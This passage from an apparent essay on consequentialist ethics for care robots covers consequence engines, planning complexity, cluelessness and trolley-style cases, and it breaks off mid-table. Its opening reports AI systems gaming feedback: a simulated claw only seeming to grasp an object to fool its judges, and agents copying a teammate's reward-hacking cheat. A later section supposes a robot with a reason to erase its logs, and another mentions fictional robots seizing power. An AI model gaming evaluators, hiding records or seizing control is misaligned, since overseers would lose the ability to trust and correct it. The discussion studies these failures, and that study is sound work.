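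The most obvious safeguard is human correction, in which Anna or a nurse tells the robot to stop prompting and the robot learns from this. It works only if people notice what is wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated claw that fooled its human judges by only appearing to grasp an object. People may also be too kind. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a possible trend for users to give cuter robots more positive feedback.

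A machine can also learn the wrong thing from a correction. Højmark and colleagues warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that training against bad behaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 software agents and found that most copied a teammate's cheat even when a label marked it as rejected. Care robots that share records might similarly spread a bad habit even after a nurse has corrected one of them.

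The last remedy is to limit how hard the robot optimises. If we apply the formula from the drawer study to Anna's table with $\beta = 0.2$, the robot helps in 31% of its attempts, jokes in 41% and prompts in 28%. The average effect on Anna is about +1.2, which is much better than −1 but worse than the +2 she had before training. Luo and colleagues also found that gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Roff suggests giving machines a sense of satiation, so that they stop seeking reward after a certain amount. With a limit of ten smiles a day, the robot would stop pestering Anna after about eleven prompts, but it would then get no reward for helping her with her quilt.

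### Is utilitarianism to blame?

A utilitarian can point out that the smile robot failed by utilitarian standards, because it left Anna less happy than before. The same problem arises with goals unrelated to happiness, such as the arm's task of opening a drawer. Dharna and colleagues describe how a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things under the table. A deontologist who penalised a robot for every detected lie might end up with a robot that told lies nobody could detect.

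This is a good defence of utilitarianism as a standard of rightness, but a weaker one of telling engineers to maximise happiness, because in practice they will maximise a proxy for it. A robot can also fully satisfy a rule against lying and then have nothing more to gain, whereas it can always try to get another smile. The longer it searches for ways to do so, the more likely it is to find one that does Anna no good.

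A utilitarian can accept this and give the robot a fixed routine of helping with the quilt, if that leaves Anna happier. But then utilitarians should often advise engineers against training a robot to raise a happiness score.

A perfect measure of happiness would stop a robot from prompting smiles to raise its score, but not from drugging Ben's tea. People who object to the drugging disagree with hedonism, and better measurement will not settle that disagreement.

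## Predicting the outcomes of a robot's actions

Even a perfect measure of happiness would show only how Anna and Ben feel now. To choose between music and quiet, the care robot has to predict, in time to act, how they would feel after each. JEREMY's users had to make such predictions themselves, whereas Winfield's consequence engine was an attempt to let a robot make them.

### Winfield's consequence engine

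Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, start from a thought experiment. A robot and a person are both moving towards a hole in the ground, which the robot can detect and the person has not noticed. The robot can turn left, go straight ahead, turn right or stand still. Before it moves, its consequence engine goes through these steps:

1. It sets up a simulation with the robot, the person and the hole in their current positions.
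2. It runs the simulation with the robot turning left and the person walking on, and records where each of them ends up.
3. It gives each of them a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. It does the same for the other three actions.
5. It applies a rule to the scores and passes the result to the robot's ordinary controller.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
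|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person's score is the same for every action, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. If the scores differ, it picks the action with the lowest score for the person, whatever its own score. In this example, it turns right and bumps into her.

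The robot chooses actions only by their outcomes, so it is consequentialist. It is not utilitarian, because its rule puts the person's safety first instead of adding her score to the robot's. Adding the scores would lead to the same choice in this table, since the collision totals 8 and the next best actions total 10 each. But if a collision scored 6 each for the robot and the person, it would total 12. A robot that minimised the total would then stand still and let her fall, while Winfield's would still turn right.

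A utilitarian who thinks the robot feels nothing would leave its score out and agree with the rule. They would disagree again once several people were in danger, because the rule does not provide for weighing one person's danger against another's. (The program that ran on the real robots did contain a sum. It added a pull towards the robot's destination to a stronger pull towards anyone in danger, but neither number measured well-being.)

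The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the paper and agreed that the robot was consequentialist. But in a passage on Robohub, she granted only that it is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration".

### One in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues ran their experiments with small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across. A second robot stood in for the person. It could not detect the hole, which existed only in software, and drove straight towards it. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half-second it could simulate the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. The ethical robot saved the second robot in every run by driving into its path, which made it swerve away.

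The engine assumed that the proxy human would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed. This was nearly true of a wheeled robot, and a fresh simulation every half-second corrected small errors. It would be less true of Ben, who might stop, turn round or step over the hole.

The results were much worse when two proxy humans headed for the hole at once. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The robot clearly had time to save one, but videos showed it setting off towards one proxy human, detecting the other, changing course and reaching neither.

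Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, trace this dithering to a lack of memory. The robot chose again every half-second, with no record of having already set off. They call the obvious remedy, sticking to the first decision, "just as bad". That seems too harsh for these trials, where sticking to it would probably have saved at least one proxy human in nearly every run. But a robot that never reconsiders might keep chasing someone who had already stopped.

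*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later design that overrides what the robot is doing only if the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2 on its scale. This prevents needless switching. But if two people are in equal danger, the two rescues might score too closely to trigger an override, and the robot would continue to its original destination unless it had already set off to help.

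Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists should decide what the rule should be. They may not have needed to defer to ethicists in this case. Ethicists disagree about whom to save when the people differ, but few would object to tossing a coin between two strangers in the same danger, and almost any choice would have been better than saving neither.

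### A competitive robot

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two Nao humanoids. One stood in for a person who had to walk to one of two buttons, the right one carrying a reward and the wrong one a penalty. The other robot knew which was right. About once a second, it predicted the results of doing nothing, walking to either button or pointing at either button, assuming the person would follow its advice.

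Let $q_h$ be how good a predicted outcome is for the person and $q_e$ how good it is for the robot. A single line of code determined what the robot tried to maximize.

| Version | Value of an outcome | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Pointed out the right button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | $q_e$ | Went to the right button itself, even if this blocked the person |
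| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Pointed to the wrong button if the person was heading for the right one |

In an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) still advocated ethical robots and looked to legislation to prevent misuse. By 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They were most worried that someone might hack the ethics settings of a whole fleet.

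Most of the danger seems to come from the predictor. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them, so it would still have that predictor without any ethical scores. Vanderelst and Winfield answer that an explicitly ethical robot is an easier target because a few rules control its behaviour, which is true, but a few rules are also easier to inspect than a large program. Their experiment is a better argument for limiting what a robot knows about people. A care robot probably needs to know that Ben trusts its advice about his tablets, and anyone who took control of the robot could exploit that knowledge.

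### Fifteen billion branches

Winfield's engine simulated each action once and looked no further than ten seconds ahead. Suppose instead that the care robot plans an afternoon in six steps. At each step it can choose between 10 actions, and each action can turn out in 5 ways, so every step has 50 branches. The number of possible afternoons is

$$(10 \times 5)^6 = 50^6 = 15{,}625{,}000{,}000$$

or about 15.6 billion. A computer that checked a million of them a second would need more than four hours, by which time the afternoon would be over. With a seventh step it would need nine days.

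Looking even one action further ahead would have made the robot at the hole too slow. If it had considered 30 further actions after each of the original 30, each decision would have taken about 15 seconds instead of half a second. In one of the failed runs, it was too late to save anyone after about ten seconds.

Allen, Varner and Zinser had this kind of difficulty in mind when they objected that no machine could calculate every consequence of an action. Cloos's distinction between a standard of rightness and a decision method protects the theory from this objection, but the robot still needs a decision method that can finish its calculations.

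*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how hard the calculation is. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as its square. If the time doubles with each added item, the problem soon takes too long for even a very fast computer. Stenseke gives the example of choosing the best salad from a salad bar, which means trying every combination because good ingredients can taste terrible together. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years to try at one per second.

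Plans have the same problem, since music and a visitor may each cheer Ben up but exhaust him together. Stenseke imagines a robot with an oracle that perfectly predicts the result of any plan. To find the best single action, the robot must ask the oracle one question per action. If it can combine any of 10 actions, it needs 1,023 questions. If the order also matters, as with a painkiller given before or after physiotherapy, it needs 9,864,100. Even with perfect predictions, the robot would still have to find the best plan among them.

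Without an oracle, the robot also has to work out the probabilities. The Utilibot was meant to do this with networks of probabilities known as Bayesian networks. Stenseke reports proofs that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is intractable in general, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. A robot that can observe only part of its surroundings faces an even harder problem. If it has to plan indefinitely into the future, no program can find the best plan in every case, however long it runs.

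Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible is less damaging to consequentialism than it sounds. The results concern the hardest cases of very general problems, while a care robot in a sitting room works in a small and fairly orderly space. Stenseke also finds intractable problems in deontology and virtue ethics, although checking a fixed plan against simple duties can be far quicker than checking whether it is optimal by utilitarian standards. Since no perfect moral machine exists, the care robot's designers have to choose between imperfect ones.

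### What approximation can rescue

Often the robot can avoid most of the branches without approximating anything. Many of the 15.6 billion afternoons pass through the same situations, such as Anna asleep and Ben reading at four o'clock. A planner can work out the best way to continue from each situation once and reuse the answer. With 1,000 possible situations, six steps take $6 \times 1{,}000 \times 10 \times 5 = 300{,}000$ calculations, which a laptop can do almost instantly. This works as long as the description of a situation includes everything that affects what happens next. But each yes-or-no fact about the room doubles the number of possible situations, so ten facts make 1,024 and forty make more than a trillion.

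When there are too many possible situations to evaluate them all, the robot can simulate a random sample, perhaps 1,000 afternoons for each plan, and compare the average results. The accuracy of an average depends on the number of samples and how much the results vary, not on how many afternoons are possible. This is probably accurate enough for choosing between piano music and a dance record.

Sampling works badly when the important outcome is rare. Suppose the robot can wheel Ben to supper by a short cut past the top of the stairs. Taking the short cut saves him a wait, which is worth 1 point, but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal fall, which is worth −100,000 points.

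$$EU(\text{short cut}) = 0.9999 \times 1 + 0.0001 \times (-100{,}000) \approx -9$$

The short cut is a terrible choice, but there is a $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%, chance that none of 1,000 random simulations will include a fall. If none does, the robot will take Ben past the stairs.

Stenseke describes a similar theoretical limit. Even approximating the probabilities in a Bayesian network is intractable in general. An efficient method exists if we exclude probabilities very close to zero, but those are the ones a safety engineer most needs to include. The designers can address this by making the simulator produce falls far more often than they really happen, then giving each fall correspondingly less weight in the average. To do this, they have to anticipate that the robot could fall on the stairs.

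More computing power would also not correct a false assumption. If the simulator assumes that Ben always sits still in his wheelchair, a million simulations will produce a precise estimate that doesn't account for him moving.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Allen, Varner and Zinser also complained that the robot would have to consider consequences "for all time". In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this problem to argue against consequentialism itself.

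Suppose the robot stops the night nurse for ten seconds to ask about Ben's tablets. She leaves later and slightly delays the drivers behind her. If one of them conceives a child that night, a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child will be born. The robot's question then affects everything that child and its descendants do. These effects are far larger than the effects of Ben's tablets, and nobody has any idea whether they are good or bad. If only consequences matter, it seems nobody can have any idea whether the robot should have asked.

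A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out a version of the argument about Hitler. By starting the Holocaust, he changed who was born in every later generation. If consequentialism were true, it would therefore be almost impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly. He obviously did, so consequentialism must be false.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves rejects the hope of some consequentialists that an act's distant effects will fade or cancel each other out. The number of people whose identity depends on the delay grows with each generation, and the effects cancel only partly, as in a random walk. If the delay has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 point, their total will on average be about 80 points away from zero. A benefit of 1 point to Ben therefore makes almost no difference to the odds that the act turns out best overall.

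Greaves replies by turning from actual to expected outcomes. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the values of two possible distant futures. The robot has no more reason to think that asking leads to the first and staying silent to the second than the other way round. The expected difference between asking and staying silent is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_1 - E_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(E_2 - E_1) = 0$$

however large the values are. Only the foreseeable effects remain, and the robot should ask about the tablets.

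Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which requires us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If all we know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, dividing the options into red and not red gives a red book a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves thinks this is much less of a problem for unforeseeable effects than Lenman supposes. She seems right in the nurse's case, since the two possibilities are exactly symmetrical and nobody can name a reason why a ten-second delay should lead to worse children.

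Someone who judges acts by their actual outcomes can't use this reply. They can still argue, as an essay also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* does, that what matters doesn't depend on whether we can reliably track it. This defends the theory but doesn't help an engineer.

Greaves accepts that some cluelessness is real. What she calls complex cluelessness arises when the principle of indifference does not apply. Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to sell ten thousand care robots. The robots might make residents less lonely, or lead residents' families to visit less often. Homes might use them to give nurses more time, or to employ fewer nurses. The manufacturer has specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, so it can't assume they cancel out. Trials can settle some of these questions, but probably not how families will treat their parents in thirty years.

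### Where the prediction stops

In practice, robots stop predicting at a fixed time horizon. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek considers a similar restriction to short-term consequences as one possible way to rescue consequentialism. Greaves's argument makes it reasonable to ignore distant effects that nobody can foresee, but a fixed horizon also excludes some easily foreseeable effects.

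Winfield's engine looked ten seconds ahead, and the proxy human could travel about 70 centimetres in that time. The robot therefore could not foresee a fall into a hole a metre away. This short horizon hardly mattered there, because the engine would detect the danger a few seconds later. It matters more when harm builds up slowly. If the care robot plans one day at a time, it will always lift Anna out of her chair, because she will be more comfortable that day, but after six months of being lifted she will be weaker and more likely to fall.

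Gradually discounting later effects does not solve this. If each day counts 10% less than the one before, a fall in six months counts about six billionths as much as a fall today.

A better remedy is to keep the short horizon and score the situation at the end of it. The robot could subtract points each evening if Anna has used her legs less than usual. Chess programs do something similar when they stop calculating and evaluate the position they have reached. The designers then have to know how much a day's exercise benefits Anna later, which the robot could not work out in an afternoon but they might learn from medical studies.

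### Planning with several moral theories

A robot may be uncertain about the facts, and its designers may be uncertain, or disagree, about which moral theory is correct. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) describe a planner that handles both problems. They object to relying on expected utility alone because it reduces everything to one number. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries count as much as one death, which many people would deny.

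The planner uses hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of imagining how a decision will look from each of its possible outcomes. If a company makes a beauty product when it could have researched a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives, it will have reason to regret the choice. If it had researched the drug and failed, it would have no such reason, because the risk was worth taking at the time.

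A plan is open to objection under a moral theory in a particular outcome if another plan could have led to an outcome that the theory ranks higher, and the theory also ranked that other plan higher beforehand. For each theory, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes in which the plan is open to objection. The sum over all the theories is the plan's non-acceptability, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest.

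Their worked case is a standard one in ethics. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before a delivery arrives in two hours. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with a probability of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. With each death scored at −10,

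$$EU(\text{wait}) = 0.84 \times (-10) = -8.4$$

$$EU(\text{steal}) = 0.15 \times (-10) + 0.15 \times (-10) + 0.1 \times (-20) = -5$$

A utilitarian favours stealing, while someone who accepts an absolute ban on theft favours waiting. If we compare only these two plans and rank the two theories equally, the method gives the following results.

| Plan | Objections from utilitarianism | Objections from the ban | Non-acceptability |
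|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Hal should wait, by a small margin. If the people responsible for the system rank utilitarianism above the ban, the ban no longer counts against stealing, and he should steal.

The planner can combine theories that have no common unit because it never has to decide how many deaths are as bad as a theft. However, it considers only how likely an objection is, not how serious, so making every death a hundred times worse would leave the table unchanged. The method also doesn't fully replace expected utility. If utilitarianism is the only theory, the plan with the highest expected utility never faces an objection, so the planner always picks it, and ten injuries still count as much as one death.

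Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version, in which a delivery arrives after 200 minutes and a decision is due every ten minutes. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin. He may be arrested on the way, has to search the house, and can leave Carla money. The researchers split utilitarianism into one theory that counts only Hal's welfare and another that counts only Carla's.

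| Theories and their ranking | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steals | 0.109 |
| Hal above Carla | Steals | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | Waits | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft equal | Steals | 0.237 |

Here Hal steals even when the ban has equal rank, unlike in the shorter version. This is probably because he has only a 16% chance of surviving two steps, so he will usually die before he finds the insulin, and the ban counts only against outcomes in which he takes it. A plan to steal therefore becomes more acceptable under the ban as his chance of dying on the way rises, although most people who believe in such a ban would object to the plan itself.

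The program solved each version in less than a tenth of a second, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the researchers supplied every probability. The method compares possible histories with one another, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. For larger problems, they suggest looking only a few steps ahead or sampling histories.

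## Rights, fairness and loyalty: when the best total seems wrong

In Hal's case, the researchers had to add the ban on theft as a separate theory, because utilitarianism does not rule out theft as such. It does not rule out killing as such either, so even a classical utilitarian robot with perfect measurements and predictions would have to kill one person if that produced the best total. Many philosophers consider this the most serious objection to utilitarianism.

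### One life against five

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the standard cases from 1967 onwards. In the switch case, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. In the transplant case, five hospital patients will each die without a new organ, and a sixth, who is in for routine tests, has compatible tissue. A surgeon could kill him and save all five.

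Suppose a hospital robot takes the surgeon's place. The objection then goes as follows:

1. According to classical utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no alternative would produce a larger total of well-being.
2. Killing the sixth patient would produce a larger total than any alternative, because five people would live instead of one.
3. So if classical utilitarianism is true, the robot acts rightly if it kills him and wrongly if it spares him.
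4. It would be wrong for the robot to kill him.
5. So classical utilitarianism is false.

The reasoning is valid, so a utilitarian has to reject premise 2 or 4, or change the theory that premise 1 describes.

All three cases set five lives against one, but most people accept turning the switch and reject pushing the man or taking the organs. A common explanation is that the surgeon and the person who pushes the man use somebody as a means. A robot with a simulator could test for this by deleting the one person from the scene and running the plan again. The five would still live in the switch case, but they would die in the other two because there would be nobody to push or take organs from. The robot could therefore distinguish the cases, but the difference would not affect a classical utilitarian robot's choice, because it ranks acts only by their totals.

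### Utilitarian replies on the hospital ward

Some utilitarians reject premise 4 and accept that the robot should kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that our moral intuitions evolved to fit normal situations and that we should not trust them in one this strange. The case is strange because the surgeon has to be almost certain that the operations will work and that nobody will ever find out, and surgeons in real hospitals never are.

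The robot's designers can't dismiss the case so easily. Their program will produce some action whatever readings it receives, and a faulty sensor or a hacker could give it false readings that match this case. A utilitarian who accepts the verdict in theory therefore has good utilitarian reasons not to program a robot to act on it. But they still have to believe that a robot really in this situation would act wrongly by sparing the patient, a conclusion most people find abominable.

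Other utilitarians reject premise 2 because it ignores side effects. If people learned that the robot killed patients for their organs, many would stay away from hospitals. Suppose the news gets out with probability $p$, and 1,000 people then die because they avoid treatment. The operation saves a net four lives, so it has the better expected result only if

$$4 > 1000p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 0.4\%$$

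A robot keeps logs, and thousands of copies may run the same program, so the real probability of discovery is surely much higher. This makes the reply more convincing for a robot than for a surgeon. However, a robot that spared the patient only to avoid the 1,000 deaths would also have a reason to erase its logs. Critics can also stipulate that the killing stays secret, and even then most people's opinion of it doesn't change.

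A utilitarian can also give the robot a rule never to kill a patient, for the same reasons that supported the barcode rule, but must show that no other rule would have better results. In 1975, the philosopher John Harris described an alternative that might, a lottery in which a computer picks a healthy person at random whenever their organs could save several others. Suppose six people know that five of them will need organs but not which five. Without the lottery, each has a one in six chance of surviving, and with it, five in six. Fear and abuse might make the lottery worse overall, but many people would reject it even if they didn't.

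The remaining reply is to count killings as worse than other deaths, much as an engineer could subtract points for lies. Suppose an ordinary death scores −1 and a killing scores −6. The designers can apply the −6 to every killing or only to the robot's own. Neither version protects the sixth patient if the robot poisoned the other five by giving them the wrong drug, because their deaths would also be killings by the robot.

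| Why the five are dying | Every death scores −1 | Every killing scores −6 | Only the robot's own killings score −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Kill (−1 against −5) | Spare (−6 against −5) | Spare (−6 against −5) |
| Attempted murder | Kill (−1 against −5) | Kill (−6 against −30) | Spare (−6 against −5) |
| The robot's own mistake | Kill (−1 against −5) | Kill (−6 against −30) | Kill (−6 against −30) |

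According to the encyclopedia, people's intuitions are less clear in the last kind of case, but few hospitals would want a robot that made up for a dispensing error by killing someone else.

Even in the top row, the robot would kill the patient to save seven people. The designers can raise that threshold by making the penalty larger, but with any finite penalty the robot would still kill the patient to save enough people. Many deontologists have a similar problem, because they think it is wrong to kill one person to save five but not to save a million, and they struggle to explain where the line falls. A penalty at least makes the designers write down a number that other people can criticise.

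### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians go wrong in such cases because they take a way of choosing that is sensible for one person and apply it to a whole society.

Suppose Anna's physiotherapy causes her 3 points of pain on Monday and gives her 5 points of comfort on Friday. She has good reason to do it, because she gets the benefit herself. Suppose instead that the robot could cause Anna 3 points of pain to give Ben 5 points of comfort. The total rises by 2 either way, but in the second case Anna gets nothing in return. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

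Utilitarians can answer that they recognize Anna and Ben as different people but deny that a pain matters more or less because the benefit goes to someone else. They can also point out that nearly everyone accepts some trades between people. When the robot plays music, Ben loses 2 points so that Anna can gain 6, and hardly anyone thinks this violates his rights.

Rawls's charge therefore can't rule out every trade. It is most convincing when the loss is severe and someone imposes it by force, as in the transplant case. When only an afternoon's music is at stake, taking turns would probably satisfy Ben.

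### Integrity, and a robot with no life of its own

The British philosopher Bernard Williams was more concerned with what utilitarianism does to the person who follows it. In a 1973 essay he described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. A weapons laboratory offers George a job, and if he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and make faster progress. A utilitarian should tell George to accept. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, because it treats his deepest commitment as one more item in a sum and cuts him off from the projects that make him who he is.

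Williams later imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If he first has to work out that morality permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". Utilitarians usually reply that their theory is a standard of rightness, so the man can save her without calculating. Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, finds this reply insufficient because the man's permission to save her would still depend on an impartial justification.

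Grau uses the 2004 film *I, Robot* to ask which of these objections apply to robots. The film's central computer, VIKI, has a law that forbids robots to harm humans. VIKI comes to interpret the law as protecting humanity as a whole, and its robots seize power to stop people from destroying themselves. Grau points out that the film gives viewers no reason to think VIKI's predictions are wrong, yet they are meant to side with Del Spooner, the detective who fights the robots.

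Spooner dislikes robots because one saved him from drowning instead of a young girl. He had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. A utilitarian would have favoured the girl only if saving her would have done more than $45/11 \approx 4.1$ times as much good as saving him. If Spooner had 40 good years left, she would have needed about 164, so her longer life alone could not have justified choosing her. Grau considers adding her capacity for joy and her family's grief, but thinks this is a stretch. On his reading, Spooner is angry that the robot calculated at all.

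Grau argues that Williams's objection need not apply to a robot. The objection depends on the agent having commitments that morality could override, and a robot's makers largely decide whether it has any. Grau adds that it may be immoral to build a robot with personal projects and then require it to sacrifice them.

Rawls's objection is about the people an act affects, so redesigning the robot doesn't remove it. The sixth patient loses his life whether a surgeon or a machine kills him. Grau concludes that we have strong grounds for rejecting robots that treat humans as a utilitarian would.

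Grau makes an exception for how robots treat each other. If some robots could feel but had no individual identity, he thinks they should follow utilitarian principles among themselves and sacrifice one robot for the good of the group. He compares these robots to many animals. He would give a robot like Sonny, who has his own personality in the film, the same protection as a person. This proposal depends on knowing which robots are individuals, and Grau admits that any list of criteria would be controversial.

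His argument about integrity is convincing as far as the robot is concerned, but in Williams's example the wife has a complaint too. She hoped her husband would save her because she was his wife. Anna can't expect love from a robot, but she might reasonably expect to be able to rely on it.

### Leaving the owner to help two strangers

Suppose Anna lives alone with a robot she bought. She has collapsed with chest pains, and a car has just hit two strangers outside her window. Before the ambulances arrive, the robot can either lower Anna's risk of dying by 20 percentage points or lower each stranger's by 15.

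An impartial robot leaves Anna, because it would save an expected 0.30 lives outside and only 0.20 inside. If the robot gives Anna's life a weight of $w$, it stays when

$$0.20w > 0.30, \quad\text{or}\quad w > 1.5$$

It is hard to defend a robot that puts its owner first without limit, because it would stay even if Anna were well and only wanted help finding her glasses.

Utilitarians have their own reasons to build some loyalty into the robot. It has Anna's medical history, so it can probably help her more effectively than a stranger. She may have cancelled her emergency alarm because she was relying on the robot. Some people might also refuse to buy a robot that could abandon them, and it can't help anyone if nobody buys it. Each of these reasons depends on the facts, so none supports unlimited loyalty.

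Robots that put their owners first can leave those owners worse off. Suppose Anna and her neighbour Ruth both fall ill while each woman's robot is running an errand at the other's house. Each robot can go home and do its owner 1 unit of good, or stay and do the other woman 3 units. Each woman gets 1 unit if both robots put their owners first, but 3 if both are impartial. Anna and Ruth would therefore do better to agree in advance to share their robots in an emergency. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined dilemmas of this form in 1984.

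A deontologist could say that the maker's promise that the robot would look after Anna gives her a stronger claim to its help than a stranger has. This claim would justify the robot staying with her, but not knocking a stranger down to reach her sooner. A more moderate design would let the robot help other people only when it could still get back to Anna in time.

### From one total to several duties

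Loyalty to Anna and the sixth patient's right to life are both hard to express as points in a total. After building JEREMY, Anderson and colleagues concluded that its theory could permit killing one person to save five, and turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross. In 1930 Ross proposed seven separate duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid causing harm, and improve oneself. Each duty is prima facie, which means it holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good, which explains why the robot should spare the sixth patient.

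Ross relied on people's intuition to settle conflicts between duties, but a program has no intuition. Anderson and colleagues therefore wrote MEDETHEX, a program that learns from ethicists' answers to particular cases. It handles one dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

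The program learned from four cases. In each cell below, the first number is the score for trying again and the second is the score for accepting.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for long-held religious reasons | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | −1, +2 | Accept |
| Medicine to ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Accept |
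| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a growth on his face, because he is depressed | 0, 0 | +2, −2 | −1, +1 | Try again |

If MEDETHEX simply added up the scores, as JEREMY did, it would get the antibiotic case wrong, with a total of 3 for trying again and −2 for accepting. Giving the duties different weights would not help. Let $w_H$, $w_G$ and $w_A$ be the weights on avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. The antibiotic and chemotherapy cases then require

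$$3w_A > 4(w_H + w_G) \quad\text{and}\quad w_H + w_G > w_A$$

Together these imply that $3w_A > 4w_A$, which is impossible for any positive weight. A weighted total therefore can't reproduce the ethicists' answers.

MEDETHEX learned a set of conditions instead. The health worker should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some avoidable harm or give up a large benefit. There are 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy), and the rule covers the 14 that the program did not see in training. The result is neat, but the problem is so small that an ethicist could probably have solved it by hand. More interestingly, the health worker must always accept a fully autonomous refusal, even if the patient will die.

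Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, doubt that the Andersons' approach protects autonomy. They imagine a company that, to raise its share price, gives false evidence that sends a manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain 1 point, the program would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it. With only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people stand to gain from violating it.

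This is a good objection to any program that adds up duties, but MEDETHEX's rule doesn't add them. A better criticism is that its protection of autonomy depends entirely on the ethicists' answers, and different ethicists might have trained it to override the manager. Hooker and Kim would rather derive limits from the logic of people's reasons. On their account, a robot violates Anna's autonomy if it interferes with what she has decided to do, but her decisions are conditional. If she has decided to walk to the kitchen provided the floor is dry, a robot that stops her at a puddle does not interfere with her decision.

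### Doing the most good within limits

Nozick used the term "side constraints" for moral limits that restrict how people may pursue their goals. A robot with side constraints first removes every forbidden act from its options and then picks the best of those that remain. With $P$ for the permitted acts,

$$\text{choose } a \in P \text{ with the highest } V(o_a)$$

A robot that may not kill patients will not kill one for his organs, whether they would save five people or five thousand. This holds even if the robot itself poisoned the people who need the organs, because killing a patient is not among its options.

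Constraints are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Every anaesthetic has a small chance of killing the patient, so a robot forbidden to risk any death could not help with an operation. Designers have to say how much risk the constraint allows. They also need a fallback for emergencies in which every option breaks a constraint.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares constraints and loyalty in a simulated search and rescue. A user assigns the agent one victim, but four others are also on the map. The agent can carry two people at a time and has to reach each victim within 45 units of time. Some squares are hazardous, and entering one breaks a rule.

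Five agents attempted the same 1,000 random maps. The amoral agent headed straight for John. The utilitarian agent stopped for anyone nearby if that raised its score. The deontic agent headed for John but avoided hazards. The utilitarian-deontic agent stopped for others and avoided hazards. The dutiful agent did the same, but stopped only if it could still reach John in time, and picked up at most one extra person.

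In one version of the experiment, crossing a hazardous square took no extra time. The agents then rescued John at these rates:

| Agent | Stops for others | Avoids hazards | Puts John first | Rescued John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | Yes | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |
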